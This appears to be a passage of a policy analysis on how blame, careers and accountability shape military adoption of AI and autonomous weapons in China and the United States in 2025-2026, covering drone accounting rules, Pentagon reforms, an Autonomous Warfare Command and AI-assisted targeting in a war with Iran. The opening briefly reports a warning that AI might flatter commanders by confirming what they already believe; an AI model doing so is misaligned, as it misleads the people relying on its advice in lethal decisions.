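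In June 2026 the newspaper warned that AI might flatter its users, according to the South China Morning Post. Such software could confirm what a commander already believes and ignore the alternatives. That would be especially dangerous where human subordinates are also afraid to disagree.

### What the PLA displays, requests and uses

For decades, China has owned weapons that can select targets. It bought Israel's Harpy in the 1990s, and its warships carry automatic defensive guns similar to the American Phalanx. Strict political control did not prevent China from acquiring these weapons, although little is known about how much freedom commanders give them. The evidence for newer systems is weaker.

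| System | Public evidence | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Uncrewed ground vehicles, undersea drones and jets meant to fly alongside crewed aircraft | Beijing parade, September 2025 | The PLA displayed them, but a parade does not show what they can do alone |
| Drone swarms that find and attack targets together | Research based on PLA procurement requests | Development |
| Decision-support software | Procurement requests from 2023 and 2024 | Demand and probably prototypes |
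| AI on uncrewed weapons | Official statements | Claimed use, with no public measure of autonomy |

In *“AI Weapons” in Chinese Military Innovation*, Kania (2020) found it difficult to judge how sophisticated the weapons that China advertised as "autonomous" were. Five years later, Nouwens wrote that no outsider can accurately measure how far the PLA has integrated AI into its forces. Probasco and colleagues caution that the requests they studied do not show which products worked or entered service.

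The requests do show that the PLA kept seeking AI despite the purge of procurement officials. Many were for small projects due within three to six months, which Probasco and colleagues interpret as a sign of rapid experimentation. A small contract also exposes the official who signs it to less blame. Many requests required bidders to have been in business for at least three years, which excludes some innovative newcomers but makes the choice of supplier easier to defend. Both practices also have explanations unrelated to blame. Comparing requests from before and after July 2023 might show whether officials became more cautious, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

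China's investment therefore counts against the claim that harsh discipline prevents a force from pursuing autonomy. It does not show that Chinese officers use autonomous systems willingly, or that the PLA would have moved at the same speed under a more forgiving system. The PLA also faces obstacles that forgiving honest mistakes would not remove. American export controls have restricted its access to advanced chips, and it has no recent combat data for training its software.

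## The United States rewrites liability, careers and commands, 2025 to 2026

Outsiders can follow American reforms far more closely than Chinese ones, because the Pentagon publishes many of its orders and reporters obtain others. Starting in July 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth changed how the military accounts for lost drones, which faults stay on an officer's record and how robotics specialists might build a career. The United States went to war with Iran in early 2026, while many of these changes were still taking effect.

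### Small drones become consumables

In July 2025 Hegseth ordered the services to account for small drones as consumables, like ammunition, not as durable property. Breaking Defense's *Hegseth orders military to ‘unleash’ use of small drones in new memo* reports that the order covers the Pentagon's two lightest classes of drones, up to 55 pounds. Hegseth wrote that these drones "resemble munitions more than high-end airplanes". He also let troops modify them in the field, removed them from joint training standards from 2009, and told the Army to give every squad small attack drones by the end of September 2026.

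The change addresses soldiers' fear that losing a drone would lead to an investigation. Like Ukraine's 2023 write-off rule, it reduces the blame for one kind of failure. A soldier who flies a drone into the wrong people is as exposed to punishment as before. Most of these drones are remotely piloted, so the order also has little effect on whether officers will trust a machine to choose targets.

Hegseth also let colonels and officers of equivalent rank buy and test small drones themselves, including commercial models and 3D-printed prototypes, according to Particle.news' *Pentagon Revamps Drone Policy to Speed Battlefield Deployment*. This removes a delay, but it may move the blame for a bad purchase from a committee in Washington to the officer who made it.

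Breaking Defense's *Training, logistics and property accountability* reported in February 2026 that Army Colonel Nick Ryan, who had earlier described the drone that soldiers called the "flying FLIPL", said liability investigations should no longer worry soldiers or their commanders. But officials were still meeting every week to decide whether the new drones were attritable (cheap enough to risk losing), consumable, expendable or durable, even though Hegseth had ordered the services seven months earlier to treat them as consumables. Ryan said the remaining question was how to keep track of so many machines.

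Ryan knows the rules well, but he is describing what soldiers ought to feel. There seem to be no published figures on whether they have flown small drones more often since the order.

### One brigade's obstacles

*Drone Dominance in Contact* (Small Wars Journal, 2025) gives a more detailed account from the 2nd Brigade of the 10th Mountain Division, an infantry unit in New York State. Three soldiers from the brigade's reconnaissance company describe problems with parts, training, maintenance and airspace that the brigade could not solve by itself.

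The company had six Vespers, small remotely piloted drones used for reconnaissance. In the 90 days between two large exercises in 2025, it spent everything on its government purchase card to repair three of them. The lack of parts put nearly 85% of the Vespers out of action, which must mean five of the six, so the company could not watch its assigned areas or follow up on enemy radio signals that other equipment had detected. Requests to higher headquarters for parts could take months.

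The brigade also needed more than 150 drone operators to put one in every squad, but it had three qualified instructors. Arranging a training flight used to take five weeks. In October 2025 the division began allowing flights in unit motor pools without notice, and in the nearby training area with 48 hours' notice. The change required only the division's permission, not new technology or money.

The three soldiers do not mention fear of liability as an obstacle. They mention the new property rules only once, to say that operators still have to look after their drones if they want to keep training. Units therefore fitted drones with GPS tags and glow sticks to find them after a crash. Soldiers can't treat a drone like ammunition if nobody can replace it, however it is officially classified.

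This is limited evidence that supply and training mattered more than blame in this brigade. The article covers a year of training that began before Hegseth's order, and its purpose was to list problems for higher headquarters to solve. Serving soldiers might also be reluctant to write that their colleagues feared their commanders.

The article does identify a lack of reward. Companies assigned small-drone flying as an extra duty when they needed to, and the Army had no formal incentive for becoming good at it. The three soldiers want promotion boards to look for drone skills when choosing sergeants, and the Army to give junior sergeants additional promotion points for qualifying as drone instructors. Rosen's theory concerns officers who hope to become admirals or generals, but a sergeant deciding how to spend spare training time faces a similar choice.

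### The Quantico speech and officers' records

On 30 September 2025 Hegseth addressed hundreds of generals and admirals at the Marine Corps base in Quantico, Virginia. Two of the policies he announced concerned blame. One would overhaul the inspectors general, who investigate complaints within the armed forces. Hegseth argued that slow inquiries and anonymous or repeated complaints had derailed careers and made commanders timid. The other would limit how long minor faults and honest mistakes stay on a person's record. He reasoned that people who expect one mistake to define their career will concentrate on avoiding mistakes.

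The change to records could help officers whom a promotion board would otherwise reject over a small blemish, because the board cannot use a blemish that is no longer in the file.

But the change, like Ukraine's immunity law, lowers the penalty for failure with old and new methods alike, so a cautious officer would still choose the established one. It also would not cover the mistaken killing of civilians, probably the failure commanders fear most, because no service would treat that as a minor fault. Federal law also requires the services to show many promotion boards any credible adverse findings about a candidate, and a defence secretary's memo cannot change that.

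Restricting anonymous complaints may make it harder to learn about bad equipment. Junior commanders already lacked a good way to report that the Shadow drone wasn't working well with Apache helicopters. Steckler recommends anonymous channels for soldiers to report failing systems without fear of reprisal. An inspector general's office deals more with misconduct than with faulty equipment, so the Pentagon could restrict anonymous complaints there and still create these channels. But a soldier who sees anonymous complaints discouraged in one setting may not trust them in another.

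Officers could also reasonably conclude that disagreeing with their leaders had become more dangerous, even though honest errors had become safer. In February 2025 the administration had dismissed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the head of the Navy without accusing either of misconduct. At Quantico, Hegseth invited officers who disliked his direction to resign. Since Hegseth wanted more drones, these changes might speed up adoption, but they might also discourage officers from saying that a particular drone worked badly.

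### The AI strategy and the risk of delay

In January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy that called for an "AI-first" fighting force. He told the department to accept that moving too slowly was riskier than using AI that did not behave exactly as its users intended, and he wanted officials to weigh such risks as if the country were already at war. He also created a board that could waive internal rules that slowed the adoption of AI, unless a law required them.

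The strategy tries to make officers see a downside to inaction, which in the model of an officer's choice can be enough to change the decision. But a strategy document can do this only if it affects how superiors write reports and run investigations. No published rule seems to hold commanders accountable for leaving a reliable machine unused.

The strategy also does not appear to settle who accepts the risk. A British commander who flies a drone outside the normal safety limits personally accepts the risk and has to justify it. An American commander who relied on Hegseth's general preference for speed would have less to show an investigator. Steckler considers such appeals from senior leaders easier than reform in the units, and argues that the Pentagon must also reward experimentation and make it compatible with promotion.

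In October 2026, Congress's auditors found signs that the Pentagon's existing rules were not slowing developers down much. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, reports that officials told the auditors the department's AI weapons and projects did not always closely follow its own guidelines. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, reports that the office that oversees responsible use had filled only three of its ten posts by February. Weak oversight may speed up development, but it can leave a commander with a machine that nobody has checked for faults, and the commander is easier to identify than whoever should have checked it.

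### The unfinished update of Directive 3000.09

The White House memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons and requires a review every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* dates the memorandum to 5 June 2026, which puts the deadline at 3 September. In early December the 2023 version of the directive was apparently still the only public one, though the Pentagon may have revised it internally.

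A clearer directive could reduce commanders' fear of punishment by defining in advance what they will answer for. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives an example of the current uncertainty.

1. A brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a particular formation of enemy tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. A person has chosen a specific group of targets, so the swarm counts as semi-autonomous.
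2. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover.
3. The drones search the area and attack tanks one at a time. It is no longer clear that these are the targets the person chose.
4. If an attack breaks the laws of war, it is also unclear whether the commander who approved the original target is responsible.

A cautious commander might respond by sending the drones only with a pilot who approves each attack. Some American weapons already operate under more human control than they seem to need. Anduril's Altius drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission while a person supervises, but in 2023 the company's chief executive said that an operator still made the final decision to attack. Fear of blame could lead a force to leave available autonomy switched off in this way, although such restrictions often come from remaining technical weaknesses, according to Just Security.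 There is no record of commanders asking for the Altius restriction to protect themselves.

CSIS wants the Pentagon to widen its definition of an autonomous weapon to include the software that combines sensor data and selects targets. If the Pentagon agreed, more of this software might need approval from senior officials before use. That would slow adoption, but it would also give a commander evidence that those officials had examined the system and accepted its risks.

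The main worry in Congress was that a quick revision would remove too much caution. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth about the danger to American troops and allies, and asked what the Pentagon would do to reduce the risk if it shortened testing or limited commanders' discretion (Gallego, 2026). Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026).

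NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the Senate's version of the bill would also put some of the directive's testing requirements into law. The bill would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI unless people exercised "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase it defines no better than the directive does. Testing would therefore be harder to cut, but commanders would still not know what an investigator would consider enough judgment.

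Summaries of the White House memorandum may worry some officers more than its wording justifies. An article in the Small Wars Journal describes it as keeping commanders at every level "personally accountable", but that passage of the memorandum covers only civil liberties and privacy. Soldiers had similarly overestimated how strict the Army's rules on lost drones were.

### A four-star command for autonomous warfare

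Hegseth returned to Quantico on 30 September 2026, this time to speak to junior officers and enlisted leaders. He announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) describes it as the military's twelfth combatant command. Each service will set up its own component, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

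The Autonomous Warfare Command is meant to bring scattered drone programmes together and connect the people who buy machines with the people who use them. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that Hegseth promised it a four-star commander and "service-like authorities". He also began introducing new occupational specialties in each service, saying "we need institutional knowledge and career paths" for people who specialise in autonomous warfare.

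The Pentagon plans to choose a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command begin operating by 1 October. It needs Congress to pass a law creating the command. According to Vincent, the planning team proposed in a memo of 30 November that Hegseth delegate whatever powers he already has if Congress does not act. A command based on delegated powers would be easier for the next secretary to dismantle than one created by law.

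The new specialties and the four-star post address the lack of reward but not the penalties for error. They partly resemble the promotion pathway that Admiral Moffett gave naval aviators in the 1920s, since a young specialist can now see a senior post at the top of the field.

| | Naval aviation in the 1920s | Autonomous Warfare Command, as announced by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the idea | An admiral within the Navy, with help from Congress | The defence secretary, with a team led by a civilian official and an enlisted Navy SEAL |
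| Senior posts | A law reserved command of carriers for qualified aviators and observers | One four-star post, with no announced rule that a specialist must hold it |
| Established officers | They could qualify through a short observers' course | No equivalent announced |
| Promotion | The Navy promoted its own aviators | Not settled in public |

Control of promotions may be the most important difference. Combatant commands normally use people whom the services train and promote. Special Operations Command buys its own specialised equipment, but the services still promote its officers. If the new command follows that model, an Army robotics officer will face an Army promotion board whose members probably rose through infantry, armour or aviation. The phrase "service-like authorities" could mean that the new command will have more control over promotions, but the Pentagon has not explained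 it in detail.

The new career fields will also take a long time to produce senior leaders. An American officer usually needs more than 20 years to become a colonel, so a lieutenant who specialises in 2027 would reach that rank in the late 2040s. Until then, people from other fields will hold most of the senior posts. The command could follow Moffett's example and give established officers a quick way to qualify.

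Creating a specialty in the Army does not guarantee that it helps a soldier's career. Steckler reports that soldiers in an Army programme for AI scholars have been promoted less often than soldiers in general. The Army's new AI officers need graduate-level education, which he expects will keep their numbers too low. The Army will not post its new robotics technicians below brigade level. Many of its drone operators are enlisted soldiers who must do menial chores as well as highly technical work.

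A separate command could give other officers an excuse to do less, because an infantry or ship commander may decide that learning about autonomous warfare is the specialists' job. Views of the Shadow drone, for example, depended on which units owned it. A former operator told Steckler that infantry units considered it a "valued asset", whereas the aviation units that later received it, and wanted it for different jobs, saw it as "just a liability".

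In July 2026, Hegseth also put uncrewed systems under one manager who reports directly to senior leaders, according to *Under new management* (Williams, 2026). Divided responsibility for buying drones had hampered the Replicator Initiative. The change addresses that problem but has little to do with careers or blame.

### Iran as a test of wartime pressure

The American and Israeli war against Iran began at the end of February 2026. It put American forces under more pressure than peacetime training does, but Iran did not threaten the survival of the United States as Russia threatened Ukraine's. The war can therefore help show how much a limited conflict changes the adoption of autonomous systems.

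The clearest success was LUCAS, a cheap attack drone that crashes into its target. Engineers copied it from Iran's Shahed, which Russia has used in huge numbers against Ukraine. SpektreWorks, a small company that may have had as few as 15 employees, won a $30 million contract in the summer of 2025, and the drone was in combat less than a year later. A Shahed usually flies to coordinates that its crew enters before launch. A LUCAS used in that way navigates autonomously but does not choose its own target.

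LUCAS reached combat much faster than the Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter that the US Navy ordered in 2012 to meet an urgent need. The Fire Scout flew within about a year, but the Navy did not clear it for operations until 2019. After accidents in 2020 grounded the fleet for months, the Navy decided in 2024 to retire it. The difference is partly because LUCAS has a simpler job. A helicopter has to come back and land near people, whereas a one-way drone is expected to be lost, so no officer has to explain the loss.

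The Pentagon signed the contract for LUCAS months before the war began, under a purchasing programme from 2022, so the war cannot explain the speed of the purchase. It did give commanders a reason to use the drone. Fear of blame does not seem to have stopped them, but their choice was unusually easy because the design had been used in combat for years and each drone was meant to be lost.

American commanders also used AI to find targets faster. Their main tool was Palantir's Maven Smart System, a decision-support system that helps people sort through images and other intelligence. It is not an autonomous weapon. An official at the agency that analyses satellite imagery said computer vision had raised the number of targets the military could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000. Adding Anthropic's language model Claude, which simplified the operators' work, raised it to 5,000.

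American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. The software could apparently process nearly 15 times as many, so something else limited the campaign, such as the supply of aircraft and weapons or the time people needed to approve strikes. Steckler argues that the faster targeting neither brought strategic success nor changed how the United States fights.

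Maven's wide use is evidence against a general reluctance to rely on AI in war, but it also shows where adoption is easiest. A central headquarters can adopt one software system without changing the habits of thousands of units. The military had been developing Maven since 2017, so commanders were using something familiar, unlike the Navy captain in the Red Sea who put off an AI update. An officer who approves a target that has been through the standard process can also point to that process afterwards.

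Working at this speed may still expose commanders to more blame, because even a low error rate produces many errors when there are many strikes. If one strike in 1,000 hit the wrong place (an invented figure), a force making ten strikes a day would make such a mistake about every three months, while a force making 340 a day would make one about every three days.

The worst known case was a strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, which killed more than 175 children and teachers. The US military opened a formal investigation, and Reuters reported in May 2026 that a US admiral had called it nearly complete. In August, Steckler still described the strike as under investigation. No final result seems to have become public by early December, and there is no public record of anyone being punished.

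No one has publicly established what part, if any, AI played at Minab. Law360's *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* reports that Democratic senators have asked for an inquiry into whether the Pentagon's preference for rapid adoption over good governance led to faulty AI-assisted operations. Responsibility for a wrong target would depend on whether it came from a software error or from old intelligence that a human analyst failed to update, and on whether someone approved it too quickly.

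The outcome could matter more to future commanders than any memo. If investigators blame an officer for trusting a recommendation that the system was designed to produce, other officers will have good reason to trust the system less. If nobody is held responsible for the deaths, officers may conclude that following the process protects them, as it protected the Patriot crew who shot down a British Tornado in 2003. Until a result is published, the case is not evidence for either effect.

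### Eight barriers, and what total war would change

In August 2026 Steckler divided the obstacles to military AI into eight groups, using autonomous drones as his main example. He thinks a total war against an equally powerful enemy such as China would reduce most of them. The table's right-hand column adds how each group could involve careers or blame, which Steckler does not treat as a separate category.

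| Barrier | Steckler's view of a total war | Possible link to careers or blame |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | More money and talent would help, but the hardest problems might remain | Little, since an amnesty would not make a machine see better |
| Culture | Leaders would cling to familiar methods at first, then give way | Strong, because promotion rewards avoiding failure |
| Bureaucracy | Reviews would speed up and caution would decline | Officials follow rules that are easy to defend |
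| Politics | Resistance would be among the first to disappear | Little for officers |
| Industry | Output would grow, but the country would still lack some parts and cheap labour | Little |
| Testing | It would speed up, with some minimum standard of safety | A tested machine is easier to defend |
| Integration into units | It would remain difficult however urgent the need | Specialists may avoid a field without promotion |
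| Human oversight | Some approvals would be quicker, but people would still make them | Strong, because those people answer for the result |

Steckler does not measure how much each barrier contributes, and several overlap. For example, a captain's distrust of a new system because nobody has trained the crew is an integration barrier, but the same captain could also fear blame.

How strictly commanders control the use of force also depends on who is in charge and where they are fighting. Pilots reported waiting about five minutes for permission to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s, but up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. A machine that reaches a target in seconds would offer little advantage if it had to wait up to an hour for permission to fire. Neither delay came from the technology, so leaders could choose to shorten such waits even without a total war.

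War would probably not change a force quickly. American troops in Iraq urgently asked for vehicles that could survive roadside bombs, and hundreds of people died because of delays of several years. Ukraine's allies agreed to supply F-16 fighters in May 2023, but the first arrived in August 2024, and pilots needed months more before they could fly them regularly. Steckler concludes that a force's prewar equipment and training will matter far more than what it can improvise during a war.

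This is a reason to doubt that combat will solve the problem of blame. Commanders may quickly come to accept a machine in wartime, but militaries cannot quickly train operators, supply spare parts or develop doctrine. A commander who takes an unfamiliar system into battle without these is also more likely to fail. This matches the case in the model where war makes both methods less reliable and the officer goes back to refusing the machine.

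### The case for testing and accountability

Steckler wants to lower some of these barriers but would keep both testing and human accountability. Testing is expensive, accounting for 21% of development costs for aeroplanes and 15% for guided weapons, according to RAND research he cites. He would leave cheap, simple drones to Ukrainian-style field testing and keep the closest scrutiny for machines that carry out complex operations by themselves.

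In May 2025 the Pentagon cut the staff of its operational testing office by nearly 74% and the office's budget by 80%. Two former directors of the office warned that this could give the forces "shiny new tools that fail when it matters most". Former directors might be expected to defend their office, but earlier weapons failures support their concern. The United States rushed the B-29 bomber into production during the Second World War before testing was complete, and lost more of the aircraft to engine trouble than to enemy fire. Marines in Vietnam received an early M-16 rifle that often jammed.

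Cutting tests could also undo some of the benefit of reducing blame. In the model, an officer who bears 30% of the blame for the autonomous system's failures narrowly prefers it, with an expected penalty of 1.8 units compared with 2.0 for the alternative, but only if tests have shown that it fails in 6% of missions. Without tests, suppose the officer thinks a failure rate of 26% is just as likely as one of 6%. The average is 16%, which raises the expected penalty to 4.8 units, so the officer refuses the system even though its true failure rate may be 6%.

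Steckler considers a "clear and enforceable accountability regime" the most important safeguard to preserve. He argues that carelessly handing lethal decisions to machines would push rivals to do the same and make it easier to start using force. He would allow full autonomy for some defensive tasks, such as shooting down a missile aimed at a city, but wants a person to weigh the danger to civilians in an attack. He admits that attack and defence can be hard to separate, as when a Ukrainian unit attacks to push Russian troops back.

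He wants the Pentagon to accept more failure in experiments and to discard bad equipment quickly, which means forgiving the officers who tried it. He also wants someone to answer for the use of force. These aims conflict less than they seem to, because a commander can be excused for a drone that crashes on a training range and still have to explain a strike on a school. Rules that separate the two cases need to be written before an accident happens, which is difficult, and the American reforms cover only the loss of small drones.

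In a June memorandum, the White House asked for better testing methods. It gave the defence secretary and the head of national intelligence 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to submit standard ways to test military and intelligence AI. Applying even good methods would require enough testers.
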